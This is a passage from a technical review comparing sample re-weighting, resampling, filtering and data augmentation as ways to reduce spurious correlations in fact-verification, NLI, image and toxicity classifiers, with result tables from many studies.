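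Kamiran and Calders also turned the weights into sample sizes. In the example, uniform sampling randomly draws, with replacement, three accepted men, two rejected men, three accepted women and two rejected women. Preferential sampling instead uses a preliminary model to rank the applicants, then duplicates or deletes those closest to the boundary between acceptance and rejection.

They tested the methods with nearest-neighbour, naive Bayes and decision-tree classifiers, mainly on census data. They reported that, for income prediction, weighting and uniform sampling both performed reasonably but did worse than preferential sampling and a method that changes labels. With preferential sampling, a decision tree's gap between men and women fell from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Which samples they copied or deleted seems to have mattered more than whether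 they used weights or sampling.

### Large image classifiers

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) make the strongest case for deletion in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. They divided the photos into four groups by hair colour and gender, and measured the error rate on the worst group.

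With weights inversely proportional to group size, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while larger networks that fitted the training data perfectly exceeded 60%. When the researchers instead cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of the photos, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the smallest network's 11.3%.

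Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a model has to memorise. A large network can rely on gender and memorise the few exceptions, or it can rely on the hair and memorise every photo in which the hair is hard to judge. If exceptions are rare, relying on gender requires less memorising, and training favours it. Deleting most of the photos from the large groups removes many of the hard cases, so relying on the hair then requires less memorising than relying on gender.

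Simulations support the explanation. With 3,000 artificial samples, 90% of which followed the spurious correlation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models levelled off at about 55%. Larger models did better than small ones when only half of the samples followed the correlation, or when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that deleting samples to equalise group sizes lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier under certain conditions, including heavy-tailed features, where extreme values are common.

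These results concern images, artificial data and groups that the developer knows in advance. The large networks also trained until they fitted every sample, which BERT may not do in three epochs.

### Known groups in text

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with tuned regularisation and early stopping, and included two text datasets. They call one of their methods "reweighting", but it is weighted sampling, so they did not test a weighted loss with fixed weights. Group DRO, a more complex method, does weight the loss, and keeps raising the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

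| Method | CelebA (images) | Waterbirds (images) | MultiNLI (text) | CivilComments (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Weighted sampling by class | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Subsampling by class | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Weighted sampling by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

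When the methods balance groups, weighted sampling and subsampling score within two points of each other on every dataset. The very large gap that Sagawa and colleagues found on CelebA is absent from these results, though the networks also differ. The choice of stopping point and regularisation explains much of why the scores are so close. When the comparison was restricted to models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, group-weighted sampling lost 12 points on average over the four datasets, while group subsampling lost 1.5. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because of this smaller loss and because it took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 33.

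Of the four datasets, MultiNLI is the closest to the problem that phrase re-weighting addresses, because its groups depend on whether the second sentence contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing". These words occur in only 7% of the samples, and 76% of the samples with them are contradictions. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest leaves about 9,100 of 206,000 samples, yet accuracy is almost the same as with weighted sampling. Neither method improves accuracy by more than two points over training without correction. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing loses too much data when the correlation affects so few samples, and that group DRO does better because it corrects less drastically.

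Small differences in this table mean little. On MultiNLI, subsampling by class gives accuracy 2.7 points lower than no correction, but the three classes are almost equal in size, so it deletes only 309 samples, which is unlikely to explain the drop. The ten-point drop on CivilComments, where the classes are very unequal, is more likely to be a real effect. Deleting non-toxic comments at random also removes some from groups that are difficult for the model to classify.

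Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, did compare a weighted loss with deletion. Their classifier predicts one of 28 professions from a short biography, using fixed BERT representations. They measured accuracy and the gap between men and women in the share of each profession's members that the classifier recognises, combined over all professions as a root mean square:

| Balancing target | Method | Training samples | Accuracy | Gender gap |
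|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | Weights | 257,000 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | Deletion | 237,000 | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Equal numbers within each profession | Weights | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Equal numbers within each profession | Deletion | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| All profession–gender groups equal | Weights | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
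| All profession–gender groups equal | Deletion | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |

Balancing men and women overall has almost no effect, because their total numbers are already similar. Deletion beats weighting on both measures when men and women are balanced within each profession. When all 56 groups must be equal, weighting does better on both, since deletion leaves only 2% of the data. Han and colleagues write that deletion lowers accuracy overall, but their own figures for balance within professions show the opposite. The number of samples left after deletion clearly matters, and it depends on the size of the smallest group.

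### Deleting claims to balance thousands of phrases

Phrases are harder to balance than these groups. Each CelebA photo belongs to one group, but a claim contains many phrases, so deleting it changes the counts of all of them. In the earlier example with 14 claims and two phrases, fractional weights balance "did not" and "at least" exactly, with an effective sample size of 7.6. Balancing them by deletion leaves at most five claims if both phrases are to remain in the data.

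Balancing labels by deleting claims removes more data when a phrase is more one-sided. Of every 100 FEVER claims that contain "at least one", about two are REFUTES, so balancing the three labels means keeping two claims for each and deleting about 94. A claim stays in the dataset only if it is among those kept for every phrase it contains. If a phrase occurs with only one label, balancing it requires deleting every claim that contains it. Most single words and bigrams in the FEVER training claims occur with only one label, so exact balancing by deletion would remove most of the dataset. Any usable method has to ignore rare phrases or tolerate some imbalance.

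Choosing which claims to delete is also harder than finding weights. Requiring a phrase to be evenly spread across labels gives a linear equation in the sample weights. If the weights can be fractions, standard linear programming can find an exact solution where one exists. If each claim must be either kept or deleted, the problem becomes an integer programme, which can be much slower to solve. Weighted sampling avoids this difficulty because it can use fractional weights directly.

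### Filtering by phrase statistics

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu et al., 2022) uses z-filtering, an approximate procedure that builds a new dataset batch by batch. Before each batch, it computes the z-statistic of every feature in the data accepted so far and lists the 20 features most strongly associated with each label. It then rejects any new sample that contains a feature listed for that sample's label. The result depends on the order of the samples, but the procedure needs no solver.

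The features include all single words and bigrams, the length of the hypothesis, its word overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT model. As in phrase re-weighting, the target is an even spread over the three labels.

On SNLI, filtering kept 127,000 of 549,000 samples. Wu and colleagues trained BERT on the result and tested it on SNLI-hard, the test samples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong:

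| Training | SNLI accuracy | SNLI-hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| Filtered SNLI | 84.93 | 80.52 |
| All of SNLI, product of experts | 90.25 | 82.92 |

Filtering lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points and brought no measurable gain on the hard samples, where results varied by about a point between runs. The product of experts, which deletes no samples, raised accuracy on the hard samples by 2.6 points with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. That result comes from a single run with settings tuned for SNLI-hard, but the difference is large. Filtering may well have removed the shortcuts, but it also removed three quarters of the data from which BERT could learn the task. Wu and colleagues got much better results when they added generated samples to the filtered ones.

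Phrases probably caused only part of this loss. The z-statistics for the hypothesis-only model's predictions are above 420, which implies that the model labels about 80% of the training samples correctly. Its predictions become uninformative when only a third of them are correct, so the filter can keep at most the 20% of samples that the model gets wrong and half as many that it gets right. This limits the filtered dataset to about 30% of SNLI, even before the filter considers any phrases. Filtering by phrases alone might keep more, but Wu and colleagues do not report that experiment.

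### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests phrase re-weighting against resampling. The closest comparison is a table in *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In it, a method labelled "Reweight" and attributed to Schuster and colleagues scores 86.4% on SNLI and 66.2% on HANS, while z-filtering scores 88.1% and 67.7%. But Wang and colleagues copied the figures from earlier papers, and the z-filtering figures include the generated samples. They also describe "Reweight" as giving small weights to biased samples, much as Xu and colleagues did, so it may be a different method.

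Re-weighting and resampling could easily be compared directly on FEVER by training BERT once with Schuster and colleagues' weights in the loss and once with the same weights as sampling probabilities, then evaluating both models on the Symmetric test set after each epoch. In theory, the average results should differ little, and weighted sampling should vary less between runs. A third model, trained on a subset in which only the most frequent give-away phrases are balanced, would show whether BERT memorises enough of the exceptions to make deleting examples worth the lost data.

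## Re-weighting compared with data augmentation

Re-weighting and resampling can only use the samples already in a dataset. If a phrase occurs with only one label, no choice of weights changes its label share. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found 340 occurrences of "nobody has" in SNLI's hypotheses, all labelled "contradiction". Data augmentation can add samples that contain the phrase but have a different label. For example, someone could pair the hypothesis "Nobody has an umbrella" with the premise "An empty street at night", which makes the hypothesis true.

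New data can also pair one claim with evidence for it and evidence against it. Suppose a two-label model gives REFUTES a probability p without using the evidence, whether from the claim's phrases, its length or a memory of its exact wording. If the claim occurs once with each label, the two samples add

−log p − log(1 − p)

to the loss. This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and the model can lower it further only by using the evidence. Phrase re-weighting gives no such guarantee, since a model can still memorise claims or combine phrases. With FEVER's three labels the guarantee is incomplete, since a claim that always comes with evidence for or against it still shows that the answer isn't NOT ENOUGH INFO.

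### Wrong labels and new artifacts

Data augmentation requires people or machines to write new text, and machines make mistakes. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) describes common errors that language models make when asked to change a text so that its label changes. They occasionally return the text unchanged, and they often insert a negation that doesn't change the label. If developers assume that the rewrite worked, they give the new sample the wrong label.

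Generated text can also contain new phrases that give away the label. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier findings that synthetic text amplifies biases and differs linguistically from human writing. If most of the generated samples have the same label, a classifier can use those differences as a shortcut to predict that label.

Wang and colleagues had a related problem with IBADR, their method for generating less biased samples. A model trained on a small amount of data first grades each training sample by how confidently it predicts the sample's label, and a generator then learns to produce samples of a requested grade. When the researchers always requested the least biased grade, the generator repeatedly produced premises that negated the hypothesis with "not". Requesting a random grade from the less biased half of the grades made the samples more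 varied and raised accuracy on HANS from 69.5% to 71.7%.

### Rewriting the evidence for refuted claims

Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019), in *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification*, generated evidence that supports claims which FEVER labels REFUTES. Their method has two steps. A network called the masker first removes the words in the evidence that contradict the claim. It learns by minimising

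−log P(neutral | claim, masked evidence) + (λ/l) · Σᵢ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the masker removes word i and 0 otherwise, l is the number of words, and λ sets the penalty for removing them. A separately trained classifier gives the probability that the remaining text neither supports nor refutes the claim. With the chosen λ, the masker removed 26% of the words on average, and the classifier classified 80% of the resulting pairs as neutral.

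A generator then encodes the claim and the masked sentence with separate encoders and writes a complete sentence, copying words from either. In one example, the release date of the film *Rio 2* is April 11, 2012 in the evidence, but the year is 2014 in the claim. The generator changes only the year. In a worse example, it correctly changes a film producer's birth year to 1930 but also changes his birthday and describes him as Chinese-born instead of Canadian-born.

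Shah and colleagues rewrote the evidence in 41,850 refuting pairs so that it supported the claims. Because a classifier could have learned to associate machine-written evidence with SUPPORTS, they also added machine-written paraphrases of the refuting evidence. These paraphrases weaken the correction. Among training claims with "did not" that are labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES, 88% are REFUTES. If every refuted claim gained one supporting rewrite and one refuting paraphrase, that share would fall only to about 64%, compared with 55% after phrase re-weighting.

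They trained BERT with the added data and tested it on 534 pairs from the second version of the Symmetric set. They also tested it on an extension of 1,000 pairs, made from 500 refuted training claims for which crowd workers wrote supporting evidence. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Added evidence | Symmetric test | Symmetric test plus extension | Extension alone |
|---|---|---|---|
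| None | 66.1 | 77.0 | 82.8 |
| Paraphrase of the claim | 64.6 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| Copy of the claim | 63.6 | 77.4 | 84.8 |
| Sentence generated from the claim alone | 65.0 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| Masked evidence and claim, one encoder | 63.7 | 78.5 | 86.4 |
| Full method | 67.8 | 80.0 | 86.5 |

On the Symmetric test, the full method gains 1.7 points, and all four simpler methods do worse than no augmentation. But the 1.7-point gain amounts to only nine pairs and is smaller than the standard error of about two points.

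The gain on the extension is larger but may not come from better use of the evidence. The 500 claims come from the training set, so the augmented models had probably seen them with both labels, while the original model had seen them only as REFUTES. This seems to have mattered more here than the quality of the evidence, since the one-encoder method gains as much on the extension as the full method does. Human raters gave the one-encoder method's sentences only 2.05 out of 5 for agreeing with the claim, compared with 3.98 for the full method's sentences and 4.15 for human-written ones.

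The 534 pairs are exactly three quarters of the second version's 712, so Shah and colleagues probably left out the original FEVER pairs.

### CrossAug

A later method changes both the claim and the evidence. Lee, Won and colleagues (2021), in *CrossAug*, start from a claim that its evidence supports. The language model BART, fine-tuned on pairs of true and false claims, rewrites the claim so that the evidence refutes it. A program then finds the words that changed, looks for the original words in the evidence and makes the same substitution there. This gives three new samples for each original:

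| Claim | Evidence says "over 30 days" | Evidence says "less than 10 days" |
|---|---|---|
| The film took over 30 days to shoot | SUPPORTS (original) | REFUTES |
| The film took less than 10 days to shoot | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |

Each claim and each piece of evidence now occurs with both labels. If BART changes more than three words, the program adds only the new claim paired with the original evidence, because making a longer substitution in the evidence often produces nonsense. If BART returns the claim unchanged, the program adds nothing. On FEVER, the program produced 58 new samples for every 100 original ones.

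Lee and colleagues also tested phrase re-weighting, so their study directly compares it with augmentation. They trained BERT five times with each method. FM2 is a set of claims that crowd workers wrote in a game:

| Training | Development | Symmetric | Adversarial | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.15 | 58.77 | 49.66 | 40.81 |
| Random word changes in the claim | 85.09 | 58.55 | 51.41 | 41.21 |
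| Paraphrased claims | 84.33 | 59.02 | 52.53 | 40.60 |
| Phrase re-weighting | 85.56 | 61.87 | 49.92 | 43.80 |
| Product of experts | 86.50 | 65.30 | 51.07 | 46.69 |
| CrossAug | 85.34 | 68.90 | 51.78 | 44.17 |

Phrase re-weighting raises the score on the Symmetric set by 3.1 points, close to the results of earlier experiments, and CrossAug raises it by 10.1. The standard deviations are below two points, so the random seeds do not explain the difference between the methods. In a single run with the published code, the scores were 59.14% without correction, 63.88% with a product of experts and 68.20% with CrossAug, while development accuracy fell from 86.43% to 85.05%. Phrase re-weighting, the product of experts and CrossAug ranked in the same order in Xu and colleagues' two-label experiments.

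Overcorrection alone cannot explain CrossAug's score on the Symmetric set. Lee and colleagues appear to have used the first version, which has 717 pairs. On those pairs, a model that ignores the evidence can score at most 66.7%, even if it gets every original pair wrong. But the set does suit CrossAug, because Schuster and colleagues built it with the same kind of cross-pairing. CrossAug leads phrase re-weighting by only 1.9 points on the Adversarial set and 0.4 on FM2, where the product of experts does best.

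Simply adding data doesn't help on the Symmetric set. Random word changes and paraphrases keep the label, so they reproduce the correlation along with the claim. With CrossAug, adding only the original claims with changed evidence raised the Symmetric score to 67.06%, compared with 61.00% for adding only the rewritten claims with their original evidence. Those rewritten claims are all labelled REFUTES, so words that BART often inserts can become new phrases that predict the label, whereas the changed evidence gives existing claims a second label.

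CrossAug also worked with little data. Lee and colleagues drew balanced subsets of 240 to 2,427 training pairs. On the Symmetric set, a model trained with CrossAug on the largest subset, 1% of the data, beat the uncorrected model trained on all of FEVER. The product of experts improved results little or not at all at these sizes, except on FM2. Lee and colleagues discuss no low-data results for phrase re-weighting, but a subset this small would contain few exceptions to weight.

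IBADR reached similar Symmetric scores without losing accuracy on the development set. Wang and colleagues expanded FEVER from 243,000 to 607,000 samples and averaged the results of three runs. BERT's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 70.0% on the first version of the Symmetric set, from 63.8% to 72.6% on the second, and from 87.1% to 89.6% on the development set. Adding a product of experts raised the Symmetric scores by another point or less.

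### Fine-tuning on a few hundred handwritten pairs

Developers can also train a model normally and then fine-tune it on a small set of corrective samples. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, fine-tuned on half of the Symmetric set (about 700 pairs) and tested on the other half. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses accuracy on its original task. The risk is especially high here because none of the new pairs has the label NOT ENOUGH INFO.

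Elastic weight consolidation limits forgetting. The "weights" in its name are the model's parameters, not sample weights. If L_FT is the loss on the new pairs and θᵢ* the value of parameter i before fine-tuning, the method minimises

L_FT(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on the original data are to parameter i. The model can therefore change unimportant parameters freely but pays a high price for changing important ones. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs:

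| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, Symmetric | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| New pairs merged into FEVER | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| Fine-tuning on new pairs | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Fine-tuning with consolidation | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |

With consolidation, BERT keeps most of the 12-point gain and loses 4.7 points on FEVER instead of 8.1. Merging the pairs into the training data does not lower the FEVER score, and it gives RoBERTa more than two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the smaller effect of merging to dilution, since the new pairs make up less than 1% of the data. They did not try giving those pairs larger sample weights, which would be a simple way to combine augmentation with re-weighting.

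The same people wrote the fine-tuning pairs and the test pairs by the same procedure, so part of the gain may come from learning their style. Utama and colleagues' uncorrected BERT scored 64.4% on the second version of this test, ten points below Thorne and Vlachos's. Scores on the same version of the test therefore aren't necessarily comparable, because they also depend on how the training data was prepared, such as which evidence was chosen for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims.

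### Contrasting evidence from Wikipedia edits

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) introduced VitaminC, a much larger set of contrasting pairs, in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. The pairs come from Wikipedia edits, where the sentences before and after a factual change can support opposite claims. A classifier selected about 305,000 edited sentences from some 200 million revisions, and annotators found a factual change in 107,056 of those sentences. A group of 70 native English speakers wrote and reviewed the claims. Where possible, they wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports and another that only the new one supports.

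This produced 325,724 pairs, and annotators created another 163,180 by altering FEVER evidence by hand. Writers were instructed to avoid copying exact phrases and values from the evidence, because a model could otherwise have learned to predict SUPPORTS from heavy word overlap. Phrase re-weighting does not require anyone to write new pairs.

The researchers trained two sizes of ALBERT. The last column shows how often a model changed its answer when they replaced the evidence with contrasting evidence:

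| Model and training data | FEVER | Symmetric | Adversarial | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, FEVER | 95.1 | 81.2 | 62.0 | 56% |
| ALBERT-base, FEVER and VitaminC | 94.2 | 91.6 | 68.8 | 86% |
| ALBERT-xlarge, FEVER | 96.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 65% |
| ALBERT-xlarge, FEVER and VitaminC | 96.1 | 94.8 | 80.9 | 91% |

The larger model reaches 94.8% on the Symmetric set, about as high as the 94% agreement between human annotators and the intended labels. Accuracy on FEVER falls by less than a point for both models. The gain is not just due to more data, because when the researchers kept the training set at 100,000 samples in a separate experiment, accuracy on the Symmetric and Adversarial sets rose with the share of samples from VitaminC.

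### Adding harmless comments about social groups

For toxic comments, re-weighting did slightly better than data augmentation when both were compared on the same data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic Wikipedia comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Their classifier had learned to rate harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic.

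For the identity terms with the most uneven distributions, Dixon and colleagues added enough non-toxic text to bring the proportion of toxic samples down to the overall rate. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. The aim was therefore to make term and label independent, as with Zhang and colleagues' weights. The new text came from Wikipedia articles and was assumed to be non-toxic. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were.

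They added 4,620 passages to 127,820 comments. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 random passages. They report that false positive differences between identity terms fell from 74.13 to 52.94, but these sums are too large for one model, because 51 terms can each contribute at most 1. The researchers trained each classifier ten times, and a tenth of their baseline figures equals Zhang and colleagues' baseline for the same data. The table divides their sums by ten and adds Zhang and colleagues' results:

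| Training | Test AUC | False positive differences | False negative differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.960 | 7.41 | 3.67 |
| Random passages added | 0.957 | 7.77 | 3.69 |
| Passages with identity terms added | 0.959 | 5.29 | 3.07 |
| Weights for independence | 0.956 | 4.80 | 2.49 |

The weights reduce both kinds of difference slightly more than the new passages do, but they lower AUC slightly. The passages make harmless uses of a term more common, and the weights have the same effect by counting existing harmless comments more heavily. The new samples in fact verification work differently because they form contrasting pairs.

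The same approach would be hard to apply to African American English. An encyclopedia contains little of the dialect, and labeling new tweets would require annotators who can judge the dialect correctly.

### Samples written by newer language models

Recent work delegates the writing to language models. Román Jaimes first looks for give-away bigrams with a modified LMI score:

LF-LMI(w, l) = log count(w, l) · log( p(l|w) / p(l) )

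Using the logarithm of the count reduces the advantage of common phrases. On SNLI, ordinary LMI ranks "in the" highest for contradiction, although only 42% of the phrase's occurrences have that label. The modified score ranks "nobody is" first.

GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premise so that the label changes, leaving the hypothesis as it is. Román Jaimes keeps a rewrite only if both GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approve it. He used 14,631 of these rewrites to fine-tune ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, and measured consistency, the share of original-and-rewritten pairs for which the model gets both labels right:

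| Training | SNLI accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning on originals and rewrites | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an equal number of ordinary SNLI samples | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Drawing new ordinary samples in every epoch prevented most of the forgetting. But the test pairs came from the same pipeline as the training pairs, and one of the judges is the model that wrote the pairs. The pipeline also never produces a neutral sample, so any recognisable trace of machine writing shows that the label isn't neutral.

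*CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) allows larger changes. The method breaks a text into subject-predicate-object statements. A language model changes the statements that determine the label, keeps those with suspect words and writes a new text from the result. The method identifies suspect words by comparing several classifiers and picking words that are important for only a few of them.

Jin and colleagues tested BERT on samples that people had edited to reverse the label. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2% on film reviews and from 70.2% to 75.8% on SNLI. An earlier augmentation method, AutoCAD, came within about a point on both. They warn that breaking up the text loses information and may introduce new spurious correlations, and they did not check extensively how accurate the rewritten statements were. Neither they nor Román Jaimes reports results for phrase re-weighting.

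Generated text can also be useful without being added to the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava use edited samples only to find the patterns a classifier relies on, then retrain its last layer on real samples from balanced groups. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. A bad edit may lead them to choose the wrong pattern, but it doesn't put a wrong label in the training data.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model unchanged. An editing model writes a version of each test input for every value of a known shortcut, such as the gender of the person in a biography, and the method averages the classifier's predictions over these versions. Under the researchers' assumptions, a shortcut value s shifts the log-odds of label 1 by

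λ(s) = log( P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0) )

Re-weighting tries to make this shift zero in training, whereas averaging removes the dependence on the observed value at test time. Averaging often performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data. However, it needs several predictions for every input, and its edits must leave the correct label unchanged, which rules out removing "did not" from a factual claim.

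### Weights, resampling and augmentation side by side

Figures marked with an asterisk come from separate experiments with different tests, test versions or baselines, so they do not show which method is better. Accuracy figures are percentages.

| | Weights | Resampling | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Phrase counts and an optimiser | Sample weights, known groups or a filtering rule | Writers, or a generator and a way to check its labels |
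| Phrase with only one label | Share cannot change | Share cannot change, unless every sample with the phrase is deleted | New samples can supply the other labels |
| Symmetric accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiment | 58.8 to 61.9 | Not tested | 58.8 to 68.9 |
| Symmetric accuracy, second version* | 64.4 to 66.5 | Not tested | 66.1 to 67.8 (Shah and colleagues); 74.8 to 85.1 (Thorne and Vlachos); 63.8 to 72.6 (Wang and colleagues) |
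| Gains on other tests* | Not compared | MultiNLI worst group: 67.6 to 69.6 with weighted sampling | SNLI consistency: 63.5 to 81.0 (Román Jaimes) |
| Change in ordinary accuracy | −0.6 on FEVER | −5.5 on SNLI after filtering* | −0.8 on FEVER with CrossAug; −4.7 after fine-tuning with consolidation* |
| False positive differences between identity terms | 7.41 to 4.80, with weights for independence | Not tested | 7.41 to 5.29 |
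| Main cost or risk | A few samples, including mislabelled ones, can count about 30 times | Deletion loses data; weighted sampling leaves some samples unseen | Labour, wrong labels and new artifacts |
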